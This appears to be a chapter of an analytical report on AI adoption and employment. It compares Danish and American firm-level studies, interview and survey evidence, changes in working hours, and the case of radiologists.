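Denmark's records come close to linking each employer's hiring and departures to its use of AI. Its statistics office asks firms which technologies they use, and its payroll register shows every wage they pay each month. In the United States, economists have assembled similar data from card payments, online CVs and job adverts. With these data, researchers can see which employers adopted AI instead of predicting it from the tasks in an occupation. Their findings differ on whether adopters hire fewer young people, partly because employers choose whether to use AI.

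### Danish firms that started using AI in 2023

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same narrowly defined industry that reported no use. The researchers needed early adopters because employment changes slowly. By 2025, the share of surveyed firms using AI had risen from 15% to 43%, and the remaining non-users were no longer a fair comparison.

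Adopters were larger than other firms and employed more people in exposed occupations, so a simple comparison of headcounts would be misleading. Bonin and colleagues instead estimated each firm's growth path in 2021 and 2022, extended it, and measured how far the firm later departed from it. For example, a firm of 50 people that had been growing by 4% a year should have 56 three years later. If it still has 50, it is 11% below its path, although nobody has lost a job. They then calculated how much further adopters fell below their paths than non-adopters did.

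| Group at adopting firms | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| All staff, after two years | 6% |
| All staff, late 2025 | 11% |
| All staff at firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, late 2025 | About 15% |
| All staff at larger firms, late 2025 | None that is statistically significant |
| Exposed occupations | 25% |
| Other occupations | 7% |
| Staff with less than two years' service | About 24% |

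The shortfall came from reduced hiring, not from more separations. The workforce at adopting firms grew older, and the decline was sharpest among young university graduates. An 11% shortfall over almost three years is about 4% a year. A firm that loses 20% of its staff each year can shrink by that much by filling four of every five vacancies. The decline is relative to non-adopters. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), the slides for an earlier version of the study, shows employment growing at both adopters and non-adopters.

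The fastest-growing small adopters grew about as fast as the fastest-growing firms without AI, and the gap between adopters and non-adopters was clearest around the middle of the range. This may be because an owner with plenty of orders can use AI to take on more work, while an owner with flat sales can use it only to save on staff. Total employment at larger adopters stayed on its earlier path, but they too shifted employment from exposed occupations to others.

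AI adoption had no measurable effect on hourly wages, but comparing adopters with non-adopters was unlikely to detect a general fall in pay. Both groups of firms compete for the same workers, so if AI made junior programmers less valuable throughout Denmark, their pay would fall at both, and the comparison would show no difference.

### The path may have been too steep

The result depends on how well a firm's growth in 2021 and 2022 predicts how it would have grown later without AI. Those years included the recovery from the pandemic. Suppose a future adopter grew by 6% a year during the recovery and a non-adopter by 3%, and both then settled at 2%. After three years, the adopter would be 11% below the path projected from its earlier growth, and the non-adopter 3% below. AI plays no part in this eight-point gap, yet the gap widens steadily, as it does in the Danish data. Adopters and non-adopters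 stayed close to their projected paths before 2023, but that is to be expected because the paths were fitted to those two years.

The shortfall was much larger in exposed occupations, which suggests that AI played a part, unless those were also the occupations where firms had overhired during the recovery. Bonin and colleagues think a firm's use of AI and its staffing probably both follow from a broader strategy, and they do not claim that AI caused the decline.

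The size of the shortfall is also unsettled. The economists estimated it at about 8% after two years in their June slides and 6% in their September paper. The June estimate rose to about 14% when they gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in size and pay. When they repeated the analysis using the same firms' annual accounts, the kind of data most adoption studies use, the margin of error ranged from an 8% fall to a 5% rise. A study that relies on annual data could therefore miss an effect of this size.

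These firms employ too few people to affect Denmark's total employment. The slides suggest that AI spread slowly enough, compared with normal turnover, for the people they did not hire to find work elsewhere. Industries more exposed to AI lost employment, but only about a quarter of that pattern came from adopters' employment falling relative to other firms in their industry. The rest arose because those industries contained more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. A study that compares industries by their exposure would attribute both parts to AI.

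### A second Danish study finds no decline

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used the same payroll register and reached a different conclusion. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including accountants, lawyers, journalists, software developers and teachers. They counted a workplace as an adopter if it encouraged its staff to use chatbots. According to RFBerlin's summary of the paper, 43% of the workers had an employer that encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% had one that prohibited it.

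Young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations fell no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces. The two groups also did not differ in total employment, in the number of jobs they created or cut, or in the kinds of people who joined and left. The results were the same where the employer also supplied its own chatbot and training. Humlum and Vestergaard describe their estimates as precise enough to rule out even modest changes.

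People who used chatbots had changed occupation more often than similar people who did not, frequently moving into IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. If AI helps people into better jobs, some of those leaving exposed occupations may be doing so by choice and for higher pay, although there were too few switchers to raise average earnings.

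| | Bonin and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter | Firm that first reported using AI in 2023 | Workplace that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 |
| Comparison | Firms that reported no AI use | Workplaces that did not encourage chatbots |
| Staff | Everyone at the firm | 11 exposed occupations |
| Last data | Late 2025 | December 2024 |
| Method | Departure from each firm's earlier path | Change since ChatGPT's release, compared with non-adopters |
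| Result | Employment 11% lower, through reduced hiring | No difference |

### What could explain the clash

The extra year of data explains only part of the difference. The central bank's shortfall was already about 6% around the time Humlum and Vestergaard's data end, but they rule out effects larger than 2% on hours worked.

Unofficial use of AI also blurs the comparison. At workplaces that did not promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% did so daily. Where the employer encouraged use and provided its own chatbot and training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Comparing these two groups captures three-quarters of the effect on hiring if that effect is proportional to daily use, and a little over half if it is proportional to any use. In either case, a real effect would look smaller but would still be visible.

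Firm size may matter more. If the shortfall at small Danish firms built up at the same pace as the average, it was about 8% at the end of 2024. If three-quarters of the people at Humlum and Vestergaard's workplaces worked for larger employers, which had no shortfall in total employment, the average shortfall would be 2%, about the largest effect their estimates allow. But Humlum and Vestergaard studied only exposed occupations, where the central bank found a much larger shortfall and where even large adopters employed fewer people than expected. Firm size alone therefore does not reconcile the two studies.

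The studies also differ in how long the adopters had been using AI. Bonin and colleagues chose firms that already reported using AI in 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard classified workplaces by their policy in late 2024, so an employer that began encouraging chatbots a month earlier counts as an adopter, although it had no time to change its hiring. A mixture of early and late starters would show a weaker effect than early starters alone.

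It is also possible that there was no effect by the end of 2024 and that the central bank's paths were too steep. Repeating Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison for small employers with data up to late 2025 would help decide between these explanations. Until someone does, the central bank's study is better evidence about small, early adopters, while Humlum and Vestergaard give better evidence that young people's employment up to 2024 also fell at employers that were not promoting AI.

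### American firms that advertised for AI specialists

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) studied the CVs of nearly 62 million people at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell sharply compared with firms that placed no such adverts, while senior employment kept rising.

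The decline in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring rather than more departures or promotions. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as the loss of a large customer, but not a decision by managers to recruit specialists and stop training graduates, which they may make for reasons beyond AI.

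Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such adverts reliably show who uses everyday tools such as chatbots. A firm can buy chatbot subscriptions for all its staff without recruiting anyone, and it would then count as a non-adopter. Firms that advertise for a specialist are probably more committed to AI, so the result may apply only to them.

### American firms that paid for AI

Payments are a more direct sign of use. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked spending records from Ramp, which processes firms' card payments and bills, to employment histories that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. Their sample has 21,559 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, which excludes a brief experiment by one employee.

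Kharazian and colleagues divided the adopters by how much they spent per employee in the first three months. The top third are heavy adopters and the rest light adopters. They compared each group with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did so at a similar intensity. The table gives the average difference over the two years after adoption.

| | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|
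| Number of firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in total staff | −0.6% | +10.2%* |
| Change in entry-level staff | −1.7% | +12.0%* |
| Change in entry-level share of staff, percentage points | −0.5* | +1.1* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

This appears to contradict Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, but the growth took place at very small firms. Heavy adopters employed only about one in 18 of the people who worked at adopting firms, based on the number of firms and their average size. The rest worked for light adopters, where total employment did not change and the entry-level share fell slightly, which is at least in the same direction as Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum's result.

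"Entry-level" is also defined broadly in these data, as the lowest two of seven seniority grades, which include about half of all staff at firms that never adopted AI. A receptionist with twenty years' experience could count, so a rise in this group does not show that new graduates found work. Kharazian and colleagues report staff numbers but not hires or departures, so a heavy adopter could have grown by hiring more people, keeping more of its existing staff, or both.

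The growth was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms. In *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, a summary for Ramp's readers, Kharazian (2026) advises young people choosing between similar firms to pick the one that uses AI, but the paper offers little support for that advice in most industries.

### Firms that adopt AI were already different

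Kharazian and colleagues document how little adopters resembled other firms even before they started paying for AI.

| | Later adopted AI | Never adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of staff | 47 | 27 |
| Median growth in staff over the previous year | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Average salary | $110,000 | $94,000 |
| In information, finance or professional services | 54% | 26% |
| Backed by venture capital | 34% | 10% |

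National figures show a similar divide. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found from a Census Bureau survey that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, compared with 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance. If growing firms are more likely to adopt AI, which economists call self-selection, simply comparing users with non-users will make AI appear responsible for growth that would have happened anyway.

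Kharazian and colleagues compare adopters with firms that adopt later, which removes lasting differences between the two groups but not the effect of whatever made a firm adopt when it did. A start-up that has just raised money from investors may buy AI tools and recruit staff in the same few months, while a similar start-up still looking for money does neither.

It seems more likely that many heavy adopters had already decided to expand than that AI caused their growth. An average heavy adopter began by spending about $11,000 a year on AI. Its staff grew by 10.2%, or nearly three people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. AI could still have caused the growth, because firms spent more on it later and a cheap tool can be very profitable. But in three of the 11 months before adoption that Kharazian and colleagues checked, heavy adopters' staff numbers already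 differed significantly from the comparison group's. Firms also drop out of the sample in months when they have fewer than five staff or spend less than $5,000 through Ramp, so the sample may miss some that shrank.

Self-selection can also make AI look worse for employment than it is. A struggling firm may turn to AI to save money, but it would have hired fewer people anyway. A European Central Bank survey found that firms using AI to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more people. Firms that invested in AI generally hired more, especially small ones that used it for research and new products. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) reports that only 15% of firms using AI cited lower labour costs as a reason.

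A firm's motive may matter more for employment than whether it uses AI. Employment changed most at small firms in all three datasets, but these firms grew in Ramp's sample and the ECB's survey and fell behind in Denmark. An average across adopters partly reflects how many wanted to expand and how many wanted to save money.

### What Anthropic's customers said

Employers can explain why a post stayed empty, which payroll records don't show. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers conducted 66 interviews with people at 58 American firms that use Claude, including start-ups, law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies.

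Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the firms said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Most of the rest came from firms that expected to grow without hiring the staff they would once have needed. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after an AI agent began checking documents against the company's rules. Another decided to do without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves.

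Strictly, only posts left unfilled when workers leave count as attrition. A growing firm that hires fewer people than planned does not shrink, but the effect on someone looking for a first job is much the same. This may be why studies of total employment find little effect even as young people's job prospects worsen.

Most customers wanted more output rather than lower costs, which may help explain why layoffs were rare. Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised output and 19% cut costs, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). Nine firms had reduced the software development, customer service or legal work they outsourced, so some of the people who lost work were contractors who would not appear in the firms' layoff figures.

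A hire that never happened is harder to verify than a layoff. Huxiu mentions a start-up that said it would need four times as many staff without AI. If it has ten people, the claim implies 30 missing jobs, but without AI the company might not have been able to pay 40 people, or might not have started at all. Managers may also credit AI with savings that a tight budget would have forced on them anyway.

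The choice of firms also limits the findings. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers looked for a wide range of businesses rather than a representative sample, and that all of them were Claude customers. Even in a random sample, two firms out of 58 would be compatible with a true share from under 1% to about 12%. People who had laid off staff may also have been less willing to take part, although the interviews were anonymous.

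Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. A finding that customers need fewer recruits but rarely dismiss anyone makes its product attractive to buyers without alarming the public. This doesn't prove bias, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted much heavier losses. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, he said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The interviews are much more useful for understanding how firms reduce hiring than for estimating how many do.

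### Anthropic's own staff

In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that juniors made up a smaller share of technical hires as the company's use of AI agents grew. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that juniors had fallen from 27% to 9% of technical recruits and from 21% to 14% of technical staff since early 2025, and that the company had tripled in size over the past year.

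However, the number of juniors probably rose. If technical staff tripled along with the company, there are now 42 juniors among 300 technical staff for every 21 among 100 before. The change in the number of junior recruits is less certain, because it fell unless total technical hiring at least tripled.

In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of managers of machine learning staff and a fifth of managers of software engineers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. But the junior share could also fall without AI. A company that has become famous and pays well can attract experienced applicants who would previously have gone elsewhere, and a company that triples in size needs people who can lead new teams.

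According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing. The newspaper noted that Anthropic could list its shares as early as November. Investors might well welcome evidence that the company can grow with fewer junior staff. Anthropic makes the AI tools its employees use and adopted them unusually early, so its experience could preview what other firms will do, or it could be a special case.

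### What managers expect

Surveys of a wider range of firms produce much weaker results than interviews with Claude customers. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to Kharazian and colleagues, about 69% of the firms were actively using AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard report that the executives saw only limited effects on employment. The 69% is far above the Census Bureau's 18%. Surveys define use differently, and in the Census figure a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with thousands.

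For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. The firms were in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes IT, media and services such as tax advice. The table shows how managers expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. It leaves out firms with no need for the group in question.

| Expected effect on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
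|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase the hiring of experienced people, because someone has to check its output. Managers instead expected this hiring to fall, though by less than the hiring of beginners, so experience seems to offer only partial protection.

The survey also included an experiment on why beginners are more at risk. Each manager imagined permanently needing more capacity for work that entry-level staff usually do. Some managers, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries. Others read about tasks that require judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing advice for an individual customer. All of them then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, on a scale from 1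 to 5.

The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and about 0.5 lower for complex ones. Firms were assigned at random, so the two groups were otherwise similar and the tasks probably caused the difference. This supports the earlier explanation based on codified knowledge. Managers consider beginners more replaceable the more their tasks follow clear rules, and a junior whose work requires judgement is safer than one who maintains data.

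Firms that already used more types of AI application were also more willing to use AI instead of a beginner. The rating was about 0.26 points higher for each additional type, out of six. A firm with three types would score almost 0.8 points above a firm with none, a larger gap than between simple and complex tasks. Using AI may persuade managers that it can replace recruits, or managers who want fewer recruits may be more likely to buy it. The experiment varied only the tasks, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The ratings also measure intentions rather than actual hiring, and only about 12% of the firms that Rost and Stephany contacted ended up in the sample.

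## Time saved and hours worked

An employer that needs less labour could also keep hiring beginners and have everyone work fewer hours. This rarely happens, and workers seem to have spent most of the time AI has saved so far on other work.

### Fewer hours instead of fewer people

The examples so far held working hours constant. In general,

total hours = number of people × hours per person.

In the worked example, software reduced the need for labour from 100,000 people to 77,000. At 40 hours each, 77,000 people work 3.08 million hours a week. If all 100,000 people share that work, each works 30.8 hours, so a 23% cut in hours replaces a 23% cut in headcount. Smaller cuts in hours replace part of the cut in headcount. The table assumes, as before, that the adjustment takes five years and that 8% of members leave each year.

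| Weekly hours | People needed | Entrants in the first year | Cut in entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 77,000 | 2,907 | 64% |
| 38 | 81,053 | 3,886 | 51% |
| 36 | 85,556 | 4,928 | 38% |
| 32 | 96,250 | 7,238 | 10% |
| 30.8 | 100,000 | 8,000 | None |

Nobody is laid off in any of these cases, so shorter hours benefit newcomers. Existing workers give up hours, and probably pay, so that newcomers can be hired.

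### Why employers seldom cut hours

If hourly pay stays the same, a 30.8-hour week cuts everyone's income by 23%, and the people with the best offers elsewhere are likely to leave first. If salaries stay the same, each hour of work costs the employer 30% more, and the software saves nothing on wages. Salaried staff usually have no hourly rate to adjust, so the employer would have to renegotiate their contracts.

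Some costs also depend on the number of employees rather than their hours. Suppose a full-time employee costs $100,000 in pay and $20,000 in insurance, equipment and training. Seventy-seven full-time staff cost $9.24 million a year. A hundred people working 30.8 hours a week at the same hourly pay cost $9.7 million, or 5% more.

Shorter hours also make professional work less efficient, because each person has to spend time keeping up with clients, colleagues and new rules. If this takes a lawyer four hours a week however long she works, she has 36 hours for cases in a 40-hour week but only 26.8 in a 30.8-hour week. The firm would then need more than 103 people on the shorter week to do the work of 77 on 40-hour weeks. They would also have to hand cases over to each other more often, and each time someone else would have to learn the case.

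### Short-time work and shared hours

Public short-time work schemes remove some of these obstacles. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, an employer temporarily cuts hours and pay, and public unemployment insurance replaces 60% of the lost net pay, or 67% for parents. Someone who takes home €3,000 a month and works 20% less loses €600 but receives €360, so their income falls by 8%. The shortage of work must be temporary, and payments normally end after 12 months.

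These conditions suit a factory waiting for orders to return. If software has permanently taken over the work, the employer may still have surplus staff when the payments stop, although people keep leaving in the meantime. In the two-year version of the example, 84,640 people remained after two years without hiring, but the work needed only 77,000. Cutting the week to 36.4 hours would keep all of them employed, and attrition would remove the surplus in just under 14 months. A temporary scheme can therefore suit a permanent fall in demand if attrition will soon remove the remaining surplus.

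The subsidy may also slow attrition, because people whose income is protected have less reason to look for other work. If the exit rate falls from 8% to 6%, the surplus takes about 18 months to disappear. The profession recruits nobody during that time, so a short-time scheme used in this way protects current workers without helping newcomers.

A collective agreement can last longer than a public subsidy. In 1993 Volkswagen and the union IG Metall cut the working week in the company's German plants from 36 hours to 28.8 to avoid about 30,000 layoffs. Workers accepted lower annual pay in return, and a 2006 agreement lengthened the week again. New York's commercial printers also shared work, by taking turns in the remaining jobs. Part-time contracts don't require a collective agreement, because people who want more free time choose to accept lower pay.

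### What people do with the time AI saves

People who save time at home can choose how to spend it. In research described by Stanford University (2026), Blank and colleagues studied the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They found that ChatGPT made people 76% to 176% more efficient at online chores such as planning travel, and that people spent the time they gained on leisure.

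People who save time at work by using AI mostly spend it on more work. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they used the time they saved for other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Their recorded hours did not change, even among daily users. AI also created new tasks for one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot, largely monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

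Recorded hours are better evidence than workers' own estimates of time saved, but they don't measure how hard people work. An employee paid for 37 hours may finish the week's tasks early on Friday and do no work that afternoon.

For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers about their active working time, which excludes breaks and idle time. Among people who had used AI in the previous week, active working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them saved little or no time. People who saved more time did not produce more, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job.

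Their own figures suggest a smaller role for leisure, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work. If people actively work for 80% of that time, a 3.8% saving frees about 3 percentage points, so leisure accounts for less than half of the time saved. Workers also had to estimate how much they would have produced without AI, and errors in those estimates would hide any link between time saved and output.

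American time diaries point to longer hours. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used an official survey in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. After ChatGPT's release, the workweek in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure rose by 3.75 hours relative to occupations at the 25th percentile.

Jiang and colleagues offer three reasons why AI can lengthen working hours. The first is that AI makes an hour of work more valuable. The second is that it helps employers monitor staff. As evidence, they found that when the pandemic sent people home, hours rose more in jobs more exposed to AI monitoring. The third is that workers with little bargaining power cannot turn the gains into free time. The evidence for this is that hours increased more where a few employers dominated local hiring.

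Diaries measure working time well, but 3.75 hours is too much to attribute to AI. The data end in 2023, when few American firms reported using it. The sample also includes unemployed people, so average hours could have risen because more people in exposed occupations had jobs. The Danish study measured actual use over a longer period and ruled out average changes of more than 2%, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. So far, AI has probably changed what people do at work much more than how long they work.

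### The forecast for radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, which software can also learn to do from large collections of labelled scans. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to outperform them within five years, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

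Breast screening provides the best evidence of how much AI can reduce the work of reading scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. An earlier paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), counted the readings in the same trial.

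| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, nearly the same as in the interim results, and radiologists found more cancers without significantly more false alarms. The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed in the time between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure.

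The saving in working time is modest. The Engineer's *AI supported mammography identifies cancer and cuts workload for radiologists* gives a reading speed of 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, 48,444 fewer readings save about 970 hours. The trial enrolled women for 20 months, so this is about a third of one full-time job. The saving could be smaller if radiologists spend longer on a mammogram that no colleague will check.

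The size of the saving also depends partly on the score the operator chooses as the threshold for sending a mammogram to a second reader, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. In Denmark's screening programme, AI reduced the reading workload by 33.5%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

Other scans usually have only one reader, so there is no second reading to remove. British consultants, the senior specialists, spend 48% of their time reading and reporting scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Even if AI saved 44% of all reading time, it would therefore save only about 21% of their working time. The number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, has been growing by 5.9% a year. If the rest of their work grew at the same rate, their total workload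 would return to its old level in about four years.

### More radiologists and more vacancies

The number of radiologists has grown since 2016. Britain had 7.5 consultants and trainees per 100,000 people that year (Fischer, 2017, *UK has third lowest number of radiologists per population*). By 2025 it had 10.3, including a small group of other specialist doctors. In the United States, the number of practising radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, only slightly faster than the population (Radiology Business, *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*). Their average income was $520,000 in 2025, 48% above the 2015 level, according to Works in Progress.

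Hospitals also kept training radiologists. American training posts increased by about a third between 2010 and 2025. RT Medical reports that applicants for first-year posts in diagnostic radiology fell by 14% between 2023 and 2026, possibly because of worries about AI. But 97.6% of radiology posts were still filled. In Britain, the number of applicants per first-year training post rose from about 4 in 2013 to 11 in 2025.

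Vacancies also persisted. Nearly one in ten British radiology posts was vacant in 2016, and 61% of those had been empty for at least a year, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Staffing crisis deepens in U.K., RCR says*. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical radiology census report 2020* found one in ten consultant posts vacant. In 2025 the college put the shortage of consultants at 32%, but that figure measures the gap between the workforce and what the college, which represents radiologists, considers necessary for safe care, rather than the jobs hospitals are trying to fill.

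In 2025, 38% of British radiology departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share in 2024, and 12% had a continuing freeze that also covered posts left empty by departures. The college blames tight budgets. Since 75% of departments also use AI, someone studying only hiring records could easily mistake these freezes for an effect of automation.

### Where radiologists' time went

AI saved little time in most British radiology departments. Among those using it to help interpret images, 13% of the directors surveyed said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and 73% saw no change. One radiologist said that AI slowed down reports on strokes because its findings needed checking and were often wrong. These answers cover 2025, and some concern tools that departments had only just installed, so they may understate how much time newer software can save.

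Growth in scanning would have absorbed much larger time savings. Over five years, complex scans increased by 5.9% a year and consultants by 3.9%, so scans per consultant rose by about 10% over the period. Some of the growth reflects a greater willingness to order scans. CT scans ordered by emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits per head stayed stable. The college believes many scans do not help patients.

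The same thing happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Doctors received radiology reports sooner, so they ordered more scans. Works in Progress reports that imaging use among insured Americans rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and that no radiologists were laid off.

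The backlog also remained. In 2024/25, more than a million British imaging studies missed the 28-day target for a report. Hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outside companies, overtime and temporary doctors to keep up. Consultants spent about 6.4 hours a week in meetings with other specialists about patients, up from 4 hours in 2015.

British radiologists have nevertheless reduced their hours. The share of consultants working less than full time rose from 33% in 2021 to 41% in 2025, typically on contracts of 31 hours a week instead of 42. Their reasons were family, health, money or further study, with no obvious link to AI. The change had little effect on capacity. If everyone had worked full time, the NHS would have had 8% more in 2021 and 9% more in 2025.

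Part-time radiologists also illustrate that maintaining professional knowledge takes a fixed amount of time. The college recommends that every consultant have at least six hours a week for training, teaching and similar duties. With that minimum, a consultant on a 31-hour contract works 26% fewer hours than a full-time colleague but has 30% less time for patients.

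## When layoffs replace attrition

Attrition can absorb a falling need for labour only if people leave fast enough and the employer can afford to keep surplus staff until they do. Rapid adoption, a recession or the loss of customers to a rival can each make waiting impossible. Freelancers and contractors lack this protection, because a client can stop sending them work without dismissing anyone.

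### When the technology spreads too fast

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, argues that the speed at which firms adopt AI matters at least as much as the number of jobs it eventually replaces. In this model, adoption is slow at first, fastest halfway through and slow again at the end:

jobs automated per year = ī × κ × a × (1 − a)

Here ī is the share of jobs that the technology will eventually take over, a is the fraction of that share already automated, and κ is the speed of adoption. The flow peaks at īκ/4, when a is one half. Doubling κ doubles the peak but leaves the total unchanged.

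The formula applies to the profession that must shrink from 100,000 people to 77,000. Halfway through, the profession has 88,500 members, and 8% of them (7,080) leave each year.

| Time for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level | Posts disappearing per year at the peak | People leaving per year at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 years (κ = 0.5) | 2,875 | 7,080 |
| 4.4 years (κ = 1) | 5,750 | 7,080 |
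| 2.2 years (κ = 2) | 11,500 | 7,080 |

A hiring freeze is enough to prevent surplus staff only if this stretch of adoption takes more than about 3.6 years.

In Levy Yeyati's model, nobody retires and no young people start work, so every automated job puts someone out of work. These people then either move into another kind of job, at a yearly rate ρ that depends on training programmes and similar institutions, or give up looking for good. The paper concludes that faster adoption raises peak unemployment and drives more people out of work permanently, though better retraining would make faster adoption safer. Firms adopt faster than is best for society because none of them takes into account that its former staff add to the queue for retraining.

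The conclusion about peak unemployment is convincing, since more people arrive in the queue at once. The conclusion about permanent exit is weaker. In the paper's baseline version, the rate at which searchers give up is

μ₀ + α₁ × congestion − α₂ × wage,

where congestion is the number of new arrivals divided by ρ times the number already searching. Multiplying this rate by the number of searchers gives the number who give up each year. The congestion part becomes α₁/ρ times the new arrivals, which is a fixed share of them. If that share is 10% and 100,000 people lose their jobs, congestion drives out 10,000 of them whether the process takes three years or thirty. The wage part doesn't change the total either, because the wage depends on how many people have retrained so far, not on how quickly they did it. Speed therefore changes when people give up, but not how many do. To get the paper's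 result, the model needs something more, such as a curved relationship between congestion and giving up, or the rule that the rate cannot fall below zero.

The model's omission of retirements and new entrants matters more in practice. In the German robot study, newcomers bore most of the loss of manufacturing jobs, and many existing workers changed occupation at the same plant. Levy Yeyati sets aside retraining within firms and acknowledges that the simplified wage equation overstates permanent exit. The model is best read as describing what happens to the surplus workers that attrition cannot absorb.

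Goldman Sachs economists examined 25 occupations that technology hit especially hard, including file clerks, proofreaders, typesetters and travel agents. 赵 reports in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度* that employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% in the five years after the technology arrived, or 5.6% a year. Attrition could cover that decline at the exit rate of translators (7.8%) but not at that of software developers (4.4%). Employment of photo processors fell by almost 60%, or nearly 17% a year, which is too fast for attrition to cover in any of the occupations discussed earlier.

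### Why a recession changes the employer's sums

In the earlier example of dismissal costs, a worker cost $100,000 a year, dismissal cost $50,000 and people stayed five years on average. Suppose software has lowered one worker's yearly contribution to $95,000, while a colleague whose work it cannot do still contributes $104,000. A recession then reduces each worker's contribution by $15,000 a year for two years.

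| | Two recession years | Next three years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker affected by software | −$40,000 | −$15,000 | −$55,000 |
| Colleague | −$22,000 | +$12,000 | −$10,000 |

The employer now saves money by dismissing the first worker, but it keeps the colleague. Without the recession, keeping the first worker would have cost it only $25,000 over five years. When business recovers, the employer does not refill the first post because the work is still worth only $95,000.

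Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argued in 2012 that routine jobs in the United States had disappeared mostly in and around recessions and had not come back. *Jobless Recoveries* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) summarises their argument that employment recovered slowly after each downturn because people who lost these jobs needed time to move into other occupations and sectors.

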